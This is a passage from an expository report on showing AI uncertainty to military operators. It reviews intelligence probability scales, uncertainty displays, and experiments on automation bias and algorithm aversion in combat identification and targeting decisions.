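One way to tell them apart is to apply the methods above to the uncertainty instead of the label. The software blanks out one feature at a time and recalculates how much the predictions of an ensemble's models differ. The figures in this invented example measure epistemic uncertainty in bits.

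| What the software blanks out | New paint on a familiar vehicle | Familiar paint on a vehicle that never wore it before |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The paint | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The vehicle's shape | 0.6 | 0.1 |

In the middle column, the paint alone causes the uncertainty, as with the new pattern in the camouflage scenario, and an analyst might ask whether other units have reported it. In the last column, removing either feature resolves the uncertainty, so only their combination is new to the model. This could mean that the vehicle has changed hands. The method shares a weakness with deletion tests, because blanking out part of an image makes it stranger, which can raise the ensemble's disagreement and hide the effect the analyst is looking for.

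### How uncertain is the explanation?

Explanations are estimates too, but displays usually present them without a margin of error. Exact Shapley values for 20 image regions require the model's score for $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations. Software therefore samples a limited number of orders in which to add the regions. In the launch-site example, the tracks contribute 20 points in one order and 50 in the other, 15 points either side of the average of 35. With 25 random orders, the typical error is $15/\sqrt{25} = 3$ points, so a display that included the margin of error would show the tracks' share as 35 give or take 3. At the time of writing, Tomsett and colleagues knew of one study on uncertainty in explanations, in which Merrick and Taly calculated the variance of Shapley values.

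Sampling error is relatively easy to deal with, but the explanation also depends on what replaces a removed region of the image and on which of several equally accurate networks the developer trained. Software can show some of this variation by computing a separate saliency map for each member of an ensemble. If three members highlight the turret and two highlight the trees behind it, the analyst should not rely heavily on the turret as the explanation.

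Another check is to disturb the image slightly and measure how far the saliency map shifts. When Nishankar and colleagues did this, Grad-CAM scored 0.27 on a convolutional network and 1.94 on a standard vision transformer, where a lower score means a steadier map. An enemy can exploit this instability, since *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites work in which imperceptible changes to an image altered its saliency map.

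Saliency maps can agree across an ensemble and still misrepresent the models. Guided backpropagation gave the same map for a trained network as for a random one, so it would probably give the same map for every member of an ensemble too, and the analyst would see perfect agreement.

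## Showing uncertainty to operators in words, numbers and graphics

Operators may see a model's probability as a word, a number or a mark on a map, and the format affects how they interpret it. Intelligence agencies have worked on this problem for decades because their analysts also have to tell commanders how likely a judgment is to be true.

### Words with official meanings

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, gives analysts seven terms for likelihood, each with a range of probabilities. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a similar scale.

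| US term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
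| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% and over |

The UK government prefers words because most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could look too precise. That reason is weaker for a classifier, which starts with a number, and converting that number to a word loses information. On the US scale, 56% and 79% are both "likely", although a calibrated system is wrong about twice as often at 56%. Coalitions also have to deal with different scales. A label with an 85% chance of being right is "very likely" on the US scale, "highly likely" on the UK scale and "likely" on NATO's, which has only five terms and uses "likely" for everything from 60% to 90%.

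Readers often ignore the official ranges for probability words. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 members of the public a forecast about 1,000 threatened civilians and asked what probability the analyst had in mind. Among the majority who had first seen NATO's full scale, 40% of those whose forecast used only "likely" or "unlikely" gave a best estimate inside the official range, compared with 69% of those whose forecast gave the range itself. Adding the word to the range made no difference. More than a third of those who read only the word answered almost exactly 50%, which may have meant that they didn't know.

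Professionals also have trouble interpreting verbal probability terms. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, tested 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets, who read the terms in English, as many people in a NATO headquarters do. Their estimates for "remote chance", which means 5% at most on the British scale, ran from 5% to 65%. The median was 30%, compared with 10% for "highly unlikely", which reverses the order of the two terms on the scale. In an older survey published by the CIA, policy offices consistently gave such expressions lower probabilities than intelligence analysts did, so a warning could seem weaker to the people who had to act on it than to the analysts who wrote it.

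### Likelihood and confidence in the evidence

Intelligence reports also state how sound the basis for a judgment is. Analysts call this confidence, and rate it high, moderate or low. A 50% estimate deserves high confidence if it comes from a thorough study, and low confidence if nobody has looked into the question.

The difference influenced a US decision in 2007 about a nuclear reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, retell the account of Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA. Hayden had no doubt that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, but analysts could not find the programme's other parts, so he reported that judgment to President Bush with low confidence. Bush decided against a strike because his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, which was hard to show with a low-confidence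 judgment.

Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how far new information could change the estimate. Each has a rough counterpart in an AI system. Provenance helps an operator judge the evidence, and the spread of an ensemble's predictions resembles a range of opinion. The third part helps a commander decide whether to wait. Suppose two vehicles each have a 70% chance of being a launcher. For the first, another drone pass would not change that estimate. For the second, a pass in ten minutes has a two-in-three chance of raising it to 95% and a one-in-three chance of lowering it to 20%. The average of those outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 70%, but waiting makes sense only for the second vehicle.

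Readers tend to confuse likelihood with confidence. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) found this among both experts and non-experts in two experiments with 1,105 people, including 41 intelligence analysts. A statement of confidence should mainly affect the width of the range readers consider plausible, but in these experiments it had more effect on where they placed the estimate. Someone who reads "70%, low confidence" may therefore think of a figure well below 70%. The US directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

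Software makes the confusion worse, because machine-learning engineers use "confidence" for the probability a model outputs. An intelligence officer who sees "confidence: 84%" on a screen could take it as a rating of the evidence. The wording "Chance label is right: 84%" avoids this misreading, and the display can describe the evidence separately, for example as "one image, six hours old".

### Overconfident readers

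Readers who correctly understand a calibrated figure still weigh it against their own judgment. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) measured the accuracy of such judgments using over 63,000 estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chance that statements about international affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true about 57% of the time, and they were wrong more than a quarter of the time when they claimed complete certainty.

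Their average Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. They could tell the more likely statements from the less likely ones, but overconfidence cancelled out the benefit, and 96% of them would have scored better by being less certain every time. They also tended to believe whatever the question proposed. When half of a group estimated the chance that one armed group had killed more civilians than another, and the other half estimated the reverse, the two averages should have added to 100%. Across 280 such questions, they added to 110%. Operators may therefore be more likely to judge that an object is a launcher when the screen shows "Is this a launcher?" than when it lists launcher, truck and decoy.

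A simple calculation shows how this could affect the use of AI advice. Before any evidence, a vehicle is equally likely to be a launcher or a truck. A calibrated model gives "launcher" 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. An officer with separate information is 90% sure that it is a launcher, or 9 to 1. Taking both at face value gives

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{9}{1} = 2.25,$$

a probability of 69%. If the officer's "90%" is really worth 57%, as in the survey, the second factor is only about 1.3 and the probability is 25%. The model's figure was sound, but the combined judgment came out on the wrong side of even.

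The survey measured quick, intuitive answers, whereas careful staff work can produce underconfident forecasts, as an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit found. A crew with a minute to decide is closer to the survey's respondents than to the Canadian unit. Officials in the survey who spent about two minutes reading about earlier groups' overconfidence scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for the rest (lower is better), but they still did worse than someone who always answered 50%.

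### Percentages, frequencies and ranges

In survey experiments with national security professionals, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) found that those who read numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information. This runs against the objection that numbers encourage rash decisions by making guesses seem rigorous. However, when the professionals produced estimates themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse. The case for showing operators a model's percentage is therefore stronger than the case for requiring every operator to enter one.

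Resistance to numbers can also fade. A Canadian intelligence unit that put figures beside its verbal terms from 2004 to 2011 got used to them after some initial opposition. In the US, according to a CIA article, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976, but US analysts still use words.

A displayed percentage should be no more precise than the test supports. If a developer checked 100 outputs that the system rated about 80% likely to be correct, the measured accuracy would typically be off by 4 percentage points through chance. Showing "about 80%" would then be fairer than showing "81.3%", because the test is too small to support the last two digits.

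Some probability problems are easier to solve when stated as frequencies. In the earlier Patriot example, a missile symbol had an 18% chance of being a missile. Stated as a frequency, this becomes "of every 50 such symbols, 9 are missiles and 41 are friendly aircraft", which also makes it clear that the false alarms come from friendly aircraft. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that 16% of people solved problems of this type correctly from probabilities and 46% from frequencies. The format can also change a decision when the risk is the same. Paul Slovic and colleagues reported in 2000 that 21% of clinicians refused to discharge a psychiatric patient described as having a 20% probability of violence, while 41% refused when told that 20 of every 100 similar patients would be violent. A command system that mixed the two formats could make equal risks look different.

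A range can show that a probability is uncertain, but operators need to know what kind of range it is. "60–90%" might be the official definition of "likely", the spread of predictions across an ensemble of models, or the margin of error from a small test. Conformal prediction instead produces a set of labels, such as "launcher or truck", with a guarantee about how often such sets contain the correct label. Writing "90%" beside that set could lead an operator to think each label has a 90% chance of being correct.

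### Colours, symbols and pop-ups

A crowded map may not have room for a number beside every symbol. A review by Australia's DST Group, a defence research organisation, lists the main alternatives: changing a symbol's colour, texture, blur or opacity; adding marks such as contours; using animation, sound or vibration; and showing information when the cursor rests on an object. According to the review, much of the published work examines whether these techniques are technically feasible.

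Dhami and colleagues compared words with two graphic formats for showing probability. Participants saw a chart linking suspects to an insurgent group and judged how likely each suspect was to belong to it. The links showed probability through verbal terms, shades from white to black, or line thickness. The researchers measured how well estimates followed the intended probability, with 1 as a perfect score. The scores were 0.80 for words, 0.77 for darkness and 0.72 for thickness, and only the difference between words and thickness was statistically significant. When a link appeared twice in the same chart, participants gave it the same estimate 84% of the time with words, 63% with darkness and 54% with thickness.

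The participants had no legend, and 19% of them took darker links to mean a lower probability. A legend would fix that misreading, but it probably wouldn't make neighbouring shades easier to tell apart. Graphics did better in an experiment that Richard Finger and Ann Bisantz published in 2002, in which people classified radar contacts as hostile or friendly. The icons became more degraded as the contact's identity became less certain, and they worked at least as well alone as with numbers beside them. Graphics suit sorting contacts at a glance, but operators need a number to apply a rule such as "hold fire below 90%".

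Fading symbols to show uncertainty can be ambiguous on military maps, where colour already distinguishes friend from foe. A pale red symbol could mean an object that may be hostile or a badly adjusted screen. Fading also makes the objects that most need checking harder to see. A vehicle with a 30% chance of being a launcher may matter more to a battery within the launcher's range than a vehicle known to be a truck, but its symbol would be fainter.

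In *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps*, Srivastava and MacEachren (2026) found that showing uncertainty generally reduced trust in the whole map among 161 people reading maps of statistical data. Whether that is a loss depends on how much trust the map deserved.

Pop-ups save space, but many people never open them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) asked 924 members of the public to read sentences from US intelligence reports and give the range of probabilities they thought the writers meant. The score was the overlap between that range and the official one, as a percentage of their combined span. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when it officially means 5–20%, scores 53%, because the two ranges share 10 points out of a combined span of 19.

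| Where readers could find the official range | Average overlap | Used it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | – |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 47% |
| In a pop-up over the term | 40% | 46% |
| In brackets after the term | 66% | – |

The pop-up group's instructions pointed out the feature. Even those who used it averaged 49%, partly because they opened it for about half of the sentences.

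### Combat identification

Experiments in simulated combat show whether such information changes what people do. A combat identification aid for infantry sends a signal from the rifle, and a friendly soldier's transponder replies. No reply produces "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. The soldier then has to combine that response with what is visible. If the target must be either an enemy or a friend, signal detection theory says to fire only when

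$$\frac{P(\text{view} \mid \text{enemy})}{P(\text{view} \mid \text{friend})} > \frac{P(\text{friend} \mid \text{unknown})}{P(\text{enemy} \mid \text{unknown})} \times \frac{\text{cost of shooting a friend}}{\text{cost of sparing an enemy}}.$$

Suppose shooting a friend is five times as bad as failing to shoot an enemy. If 80% of "unknown" targets are enemies, the threshold for shooting is a likelihood ratio of $0.25 \times 5 = 1.25$, so slight visual evidence is enough. If only 60% are enemies, the threshold is 3.3 and the soldier needs a much clearer view. A soldier who does not know the percentage cannot tell which threshold to use.

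Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands tested in 2009 whether telling people how reliable an aid is changes how they rely on it. In a simulated combat task, 24 people worked without the aid and with versions of differing reliability, and half of them were told how reliable each version was. The informed participants' willingness to fire followed the aid's reliability more closely than the other participants' did. This was an improvement in how they relied on the aid, which does not necessarily mean they were better at telling friend from enemy. Participants' reliance was related to their trust in the aid but not to their beliefs about its reliability, so telling people a reliability figure may not be enough to make them act on it.

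In 2011, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested ways to display the reliability of a target identification aid. They compared a pie chart with a mesh of randomly scattered coloured cells, and placed each either within the identity symbol or apart from it. People relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability appeared within the symbol, and they distinguished targets better with the mesh than with the pie chart. In a second experiment, which showed still scenes briefly, the mesh had this advantage only when the aid was less reliable.

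### Confidence that changes from case to case

A soldier who knows only an aid's average reliability cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter studied this problem in 2006 with 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. A neural-network aid helped the pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft, which can cause a stall (a sudden loss of lift). Each pilot flew 28 approaches. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence updated as they flew.

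Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. They made these gains in a task that left little time for reflection. The gains depended on the displayed confidence being informative about the case at hand, so the same display could do harm if a detector still reported 95% confidence when shown decoys.

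### Advice on several unmanned vehicles

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army's research laboratory divided what an advisory system can show into three levels: its current plan, its reasoning, and the outcomes it predicts and their likelihood. They call this agent transparency. In 2016 Joseph Mercado, Chen and others tested it with 30 people who directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended a first and a second plan. It was wrong in three of the eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent.

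Each participant used displays with one, two and all three levels. With more levels, participants made better decisions about which plan to use, reported higher trust and gave higher usability ratings. Response time and workload did not increase. But the fullest display added both predictions and uncertainty, so the experiment could not show which had helped. Kimberly Stowers and colleagues reviewed this experiment and a follow-up that separated the two, and concluded that transparency improved performance but that showing uncertainty might reduce trust and usability.

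More information can also make decisions worse. Julia Wright, Chen and colleagues had 60 people guide a convoy while software suggested route changes, about a third of which were wrong. People who saw the reason for each suggestion performed better and accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw no reasons. A third group, who saw both the reasons and how old the information was, performed worse than the group who saw only reasons and showed more automation bias, apparently because they had to work out for themselves how much the age mattered.

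That result is a concern after the Minab strike, where the age of the information was reportedly the crucial warning. It suggests that software should display what a date implies as well as the date itself. For example, a label could read "Image from 2013; use of building may have changed" instead of just "2013", so that the operator doesn't have to work out why the age matters.

Later research mostly supports transparency. Koen van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments and found promising effects on performance and situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next), without extra workload. But transparent displays usually add several kinds of information at once, so the review is weaker evidence for showing uncertainty in particular.

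### Labels on a tactical map and decisions under time pressure

*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) reports the experiment closest to a present-day command display. The experiment used a version of the Tactical Awareness Kit, a shared map, with targets identified by simulated AI. One design printed the probabilities for each target's identity in a label. Another showed a dot that users had to hover over to see the probabilities. The label produced the highest situation awareness and ensured that users read all the relevant probabilities. The published summary reports a small sample but no scores, and it does not report whether users made better decisions. The scenario also paused at decision points while the researchers tested users' awareness, so the result may not hold in a real battle, which does not pause.

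Labels should have a greater advantage over pop-ups when time is short. If each pop-up takes two seconds, checking 15 tracks uses half of the minute that the Patriot crew had in 2003. But 15 labels also take time to read, and they may cover one another on the map. None of the experiments above compared the same display under short and long deadlines, so they do not show how many labels are too many. The pilots' results show only that people can use a changing confidence display during another task.

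Uncertainty can also slow people down. In a US Navy experiment, Marines with less experience of command posts were more likely to wait when enemy strength and position were uncertain, while those with substantial experience were unaffected. Waiting is sensible if better information is coming, so a display could help by showing the time of the next drone pass beside the probability.

### What belongs on the main display

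A detail belongs on the main display if it could change the decision and the operator would otherwise have no reason to look for it. Details for checking a doubt the operator already has can be shown only when the operator clicks for them.

| Detail | Place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded chance that the label is right | Beside the label | Readers often leave pop-ups closed |
| Main alternative, such as "or civilian truck" | Beside the label | People lean towards the one answer in front of them |
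| Warning of an unfamiliar input, outdated evidence or conflicting sources | Beside the label, only when it applies | The probability alone may look reassuring |
| List of sources and original images | Behind a click | Useful once there is a reason to check |
| Explanation of the label, such as a saliency map | Behind a click | Takes time to interpret and may be unfaithful |
| Ensemble outputs and calibration tests | Behind a click | Analysts and auditors need them more than a crew does |

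A map with hundreds of objects has no room for a full uncertainty label on each one. The software could show a simple graphic for most of them and open the full label when an operator selects an object for action. The operator would then see the uncertainty before giving the order, without having to remember to look for it.

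## Experiments on how people rely on AI advice

Even with a well-designed label, operators may accept advice they should have rejected, or the reverse. To measure how often this happens, researchers need experiments in which they know which advice was wrong.

### The four outcomes of advice

| | The person follows it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct use | Often counted as algorithm aversion |
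| The advice is wrong | Often counted as automation bias | Correct rejection |

The table leaves out the other form of automation bias, missing what the system missed.

Appropriate reliance requires the ability to tell right advice from wrong, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) stresses, and an acceptance rate does not measure that ability. Suppose two operators each receive 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right, and each accepts 80. The first accepts exactly the right ones and so is right in all 100 cases. The second accepts 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones, the expected result of choosing at random, and is right in only 68 cases, fewer than the 80 that accepting everything would have given.

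In general, let $a$ be the share of advice that is right, $H$ the share of right advice that a person follows and $F$ the share of wrong advice that the person follows. For yes-or-no questions,

$$\text{accepted} = aH + (1-a)F, \qquad \text{correct} = aH + (1-a)(1-F).$$

Good reliance means a high $H$ and a low $F$, and a study can measure $F$ only if some of the advice is wrong. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), research on advice has typically measured acceptance. Some studies instead compare the accuracy of people with AI to that of people alone, which is more informative but does not separate accepting wrong advice from rejecting correct advice.

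A person who already had the right answer also appears to "follow" right advice without having needed it. Researchers can deal with this by recording an answer before they show the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two measures built on this idea:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switches to right advice}}{\text{cases with a wrong first answer and right advice}},$$

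$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept}}{\text{cases with a right first answer and wrong advice}}.$$

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a 2023 preprint of a 2024 journal article, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

1. Participants practised telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones in five rounds, with no time limit and immediate feedback.
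2. In ten further rounds they had 10 or 7 seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden.
3. After their first answer, most rounds offered a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The description said either that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or that both were still under way.
4. Participants kept or changed their answer.

The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was right, so about half were right. Participants did not know this.

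Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate of changing answers was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as algorithm aversion among novices, automation bias among people who know a little about AI, and a better balance among those who know a lot.

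However, participants could switch to right advice as well as wrong advice, so a group that switches more is not necessarily more biased. Participants also averaged 2.65 out of 5 in the practice rounds, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is close to guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer over a tested adviser's. Consistent with this, people who got every practice round wrong switched in more than 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

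One of the preprint's additional results is better evidence for the theory because it measures the share of switches that were corrections. Among people with low practice scores, that share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Someone who was guessing and switched at random would score roughly 50%. However, few participants were near the top of the AI background scale; only 25 of about 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

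The adviser's description had a small effect. Describing the adviser as extensively tested and trained raised switching by less than 2 percentage points. People switched most often for a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they preferred the AI.

### West Point cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. It compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

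| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds in the comparison | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and about equally prone to algorithm aversion. The conclusion about automation bias has more support.

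#### Do better practice scores explain the gap?

The cadets were much better at the task, so they had more reason to stick to their answers. When Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice score, age, sex, AI background and trust in AI, the gap remained. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. (These rates are about twice those in the table, which also counts the rounds with right advice.)

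Measured practice scores therefore do not account for the gap, but skill still might. The scores are a rough measure of skill because they are out of five and the practice rounds had no time limit. Someone who gets 77% right in the long run will typically score about 19 percentage points above or below that on five questions. Adjusting for these scores removes only part of skill's effect.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot show that military training made the difference either. The cadets took part three years after the civilians, came from one academy and received a little course credit. After controlling for the other factors, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which weakens the idea that education about AI protected the cadets. However, that test was designed to detect only a steady rise or fall with AI background, so it would have missed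 a curve like the one in the nine-country study.

#### How many cadets really rejected right advice?

The comparison seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI already agreed, although the paper describes it as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and four-ninths of these, or about 524, should have included AI advice, which is close to the 516 in the table.

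If so, the aversion figures are far too high. About half of the 516 rounds, or 258, would have contained correct advice, and the 229 "rejections" would make up 89% of those rounds. Most of the rejections probably came from cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

A rough correction is to assume that first answers were as accurate as they were during practice. The cadets would then have disagreed with right advice in about 59 rounds and switched in 29 of them, a relative AI reliance of about 49%. For civilians, the same calculation gives 78 switches in 382 disagreements, or 20%. Relative self-reliance would be about 90% for cadets and 65% for civilians. On these estimates, the cadets were better than the civilians at both using right advice and resisting wrong advice. The true figures could be quite different, because participants were probably less accurate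 under time pressure than during practice.

#### The "high confidence" label

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained (8.5% against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues call this the high-confidence condition and interpret the result as a response to signals of justified confidence. But they assigned the description at random, so it did not predict whether the advice was right, and responding to it could not make the cadets more accurate. The result does show that cadets pay attention to claims about testing, which would help them if the claims were true but hurt them if a contractor exaggerated.

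Those two percentages come from the paper's text, which gives lower switching rates than its tables. In the tables, cadets switched in 14% of rounds with advice overall and civilians in 23%. The text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, and the paper does not explain the difference. For civilians, the text's rates for AI advice (12.1%) and human advice (11.1%) add up to the table's 23%. The text's rates may therefore be the switches for each kind of adviser divided by all the rounds with advice, which would roughly halve them. The cadets' two rates add up to 12.6% rather than 14%, so this explanation fits them less well. By either set of figures, cadets switched roughly 40% less often than civilians.

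#### Attitudes and behaviour

The cadets were also more sceptical of AI than civilians in a survey of attitudes. More cadets disagreed than agreed, by 7 percentage points, that AI is on balance more accurate than people, while among civilians agreement led by 27 points. But neither general trust in AI nor AI background predicted who followed wrong advice, so the cadets' scepticism may not be why they resisted it. Paul Lushenko has surveyed US cadets and officers about their trust in military AI, and those results also describe attitudes rather than how people treat a recommendation on a screen.

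### Israeli personnel and strike approvals

The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare*, by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. It reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who used a close replica of an AI system for choosing targets. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants were to assess intelligence from either AI or human analysts in simulated decisions.

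Shereshevsky (2026) summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Giving them more detailed information eliminated the gap. The abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces, calls the gap algorithmic aversion and reports that explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations.

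These results count against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. They do not show that participants rejected too many recommendations, because neither summary reports whether any recommendation was wrong. If the AI makes more mistakes than human analysts do, it is sensible to approve fewer of its targets.

Participants who prefer human analysts can still show automation bias. Suppose only half of the recommended targets are sound, and participants approve 60% of the AI's recommendations and 70% of the analysts'. They trust the AI less, but they still approve too many of its targets.

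The effect of the extra detail is ambiguous for the same reason. Explanations might, for example, raise approvals from 60 to 70 out of 100. If all ten additional targets are sound, the explanations improved judgment. If two of the ten are mistakes, and a fifth of all the recommendations were also mistaken, participants only became easier to persuade. To distinguish these cases, an experiment would need to give detailed explanations for wrong recommendations and count how many participants rejected those recommendations.

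### Australian trainee officers and labels on video

In 2024, researchers in Canberra tested whether AI labels on a video change decisions to shoot. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues) gives the full account. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues), a journal article, discusses the same experiment, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

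Eighty-one trainee officers each played a gunner protecting colleagues from a distance. In clips of about 20 seconds, a person appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the participant clicked to shoot or let the clip run. Some clips had labels imitating vision software's output, and some of the labels were wrong. Labels made no clear difference in a first round with 54 participants, so the researchers darkened and blurred the clips for the other 27.

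| Share of decisions that were correct | Right label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear video | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred video | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues attribute these figures to one of their two sets of clips, but the figures average out to the results for both sets combined.

None of the differences between labels was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out effects that would be important in combat. Chance alone would typically shift the difference between two figures by about 4 percentage points for clear video, where each figure is based on about 216 decisions, and by about 6 points for blurred video.

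Participants also had reasons to ignore the labels. The researchers had told them that labels could be wrong, and many reported that they stopped trusting the system after its first visible mistake. They also had twenty seconds, which was enough time to look for themselves. Dobos and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see.

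That confidence was often misplaced. According to the statistical model, when clear video showed a person in military clothing with a wrong label, participants made the right choice 94% of the time if the person held a rifle, but only 32% if the person held an unusually shaped camera. About two-thirds would have shot the person with the camera. Elsewhere, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write that participants were right 96% of the time when they should have held fire, and infer that participants hesitated to shoot. This conflicts with the model's result. The 96% is probably the share of decisions to hold fire that were correct, which would mean that participants shot too readily.

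An accurate "camera" label could have helped most in those clips. But the model estimates only one average effect of labels for each set of clips, so it does not show whether such a label saved anyone.

Some participants felt that the labels had influenced their decisions, but the decisions themselves showed no such pattern. With blurred video, participants reported a positive effect from correct labels in 38% of responses and a negative effect from wrong labels in 45%.

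### Explanations and confidence scores in civilian tests

Civilian research offers far more experiments with known right answers. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 of them. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23. The losses were mostly in decision tasks, the kind most like approving a target.

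People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the stronger partner, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, presumably because people overrode good advice more often than they caught bad advice. Neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference on average.

In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked people to predict strangers' incomes with AI help. Showing people the AI's confidence led them to rely on the AI more when it was more likely to be right, but did not make their final predictions more accurate. This was probably because they knew little that the AI did not, so they could not do better when it was unsure. The explanations they were shown did not lead them to rely on the AI more when it was more likely to be right. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept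 the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

Newer language models may change this for some tasks. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared types of support on visual puzzles, in which people infer the missing panel of a pattern, and on logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten, and put 20 people in each group.

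| Task and support | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzle, language-model explanation | 84% | 16% | 57% |
| Visual puzzle, probabilities | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| Logic, answer only | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| Logic, language-model explanation | 89% | 48% | 73% |
| Logic, expert's explanation | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| Logic, probabilities | 55% | 35% | 47% |

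On the visual puzzles, people without AI scored 25%, and every form of AI support roughly doubled that. The differences between forms of support were not statistically significant, although people who saw probabilities corrected more errors in this sample. On the logic questions, people who read the language model's explanation did clearly better than the other groups and were the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60%.

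A plausible reason is that a reader can check a written argument against the question, and a flaw in the argument may reveal a wrong answer. A written description of a visual pattern is harder to check. An intelligence summary with its sources attached resembles the logic questions more than a radar image does, so explanations may help a staff officer more than a sensor operator. Even in the best group, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

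The choice of questions may have put probabilities at a disadvantage. If researchers pick questions so that four in ten of the AI's answers are wrong, the displayed probabilities may not be calibrated on those questions, even if they were calibrated on the full set.

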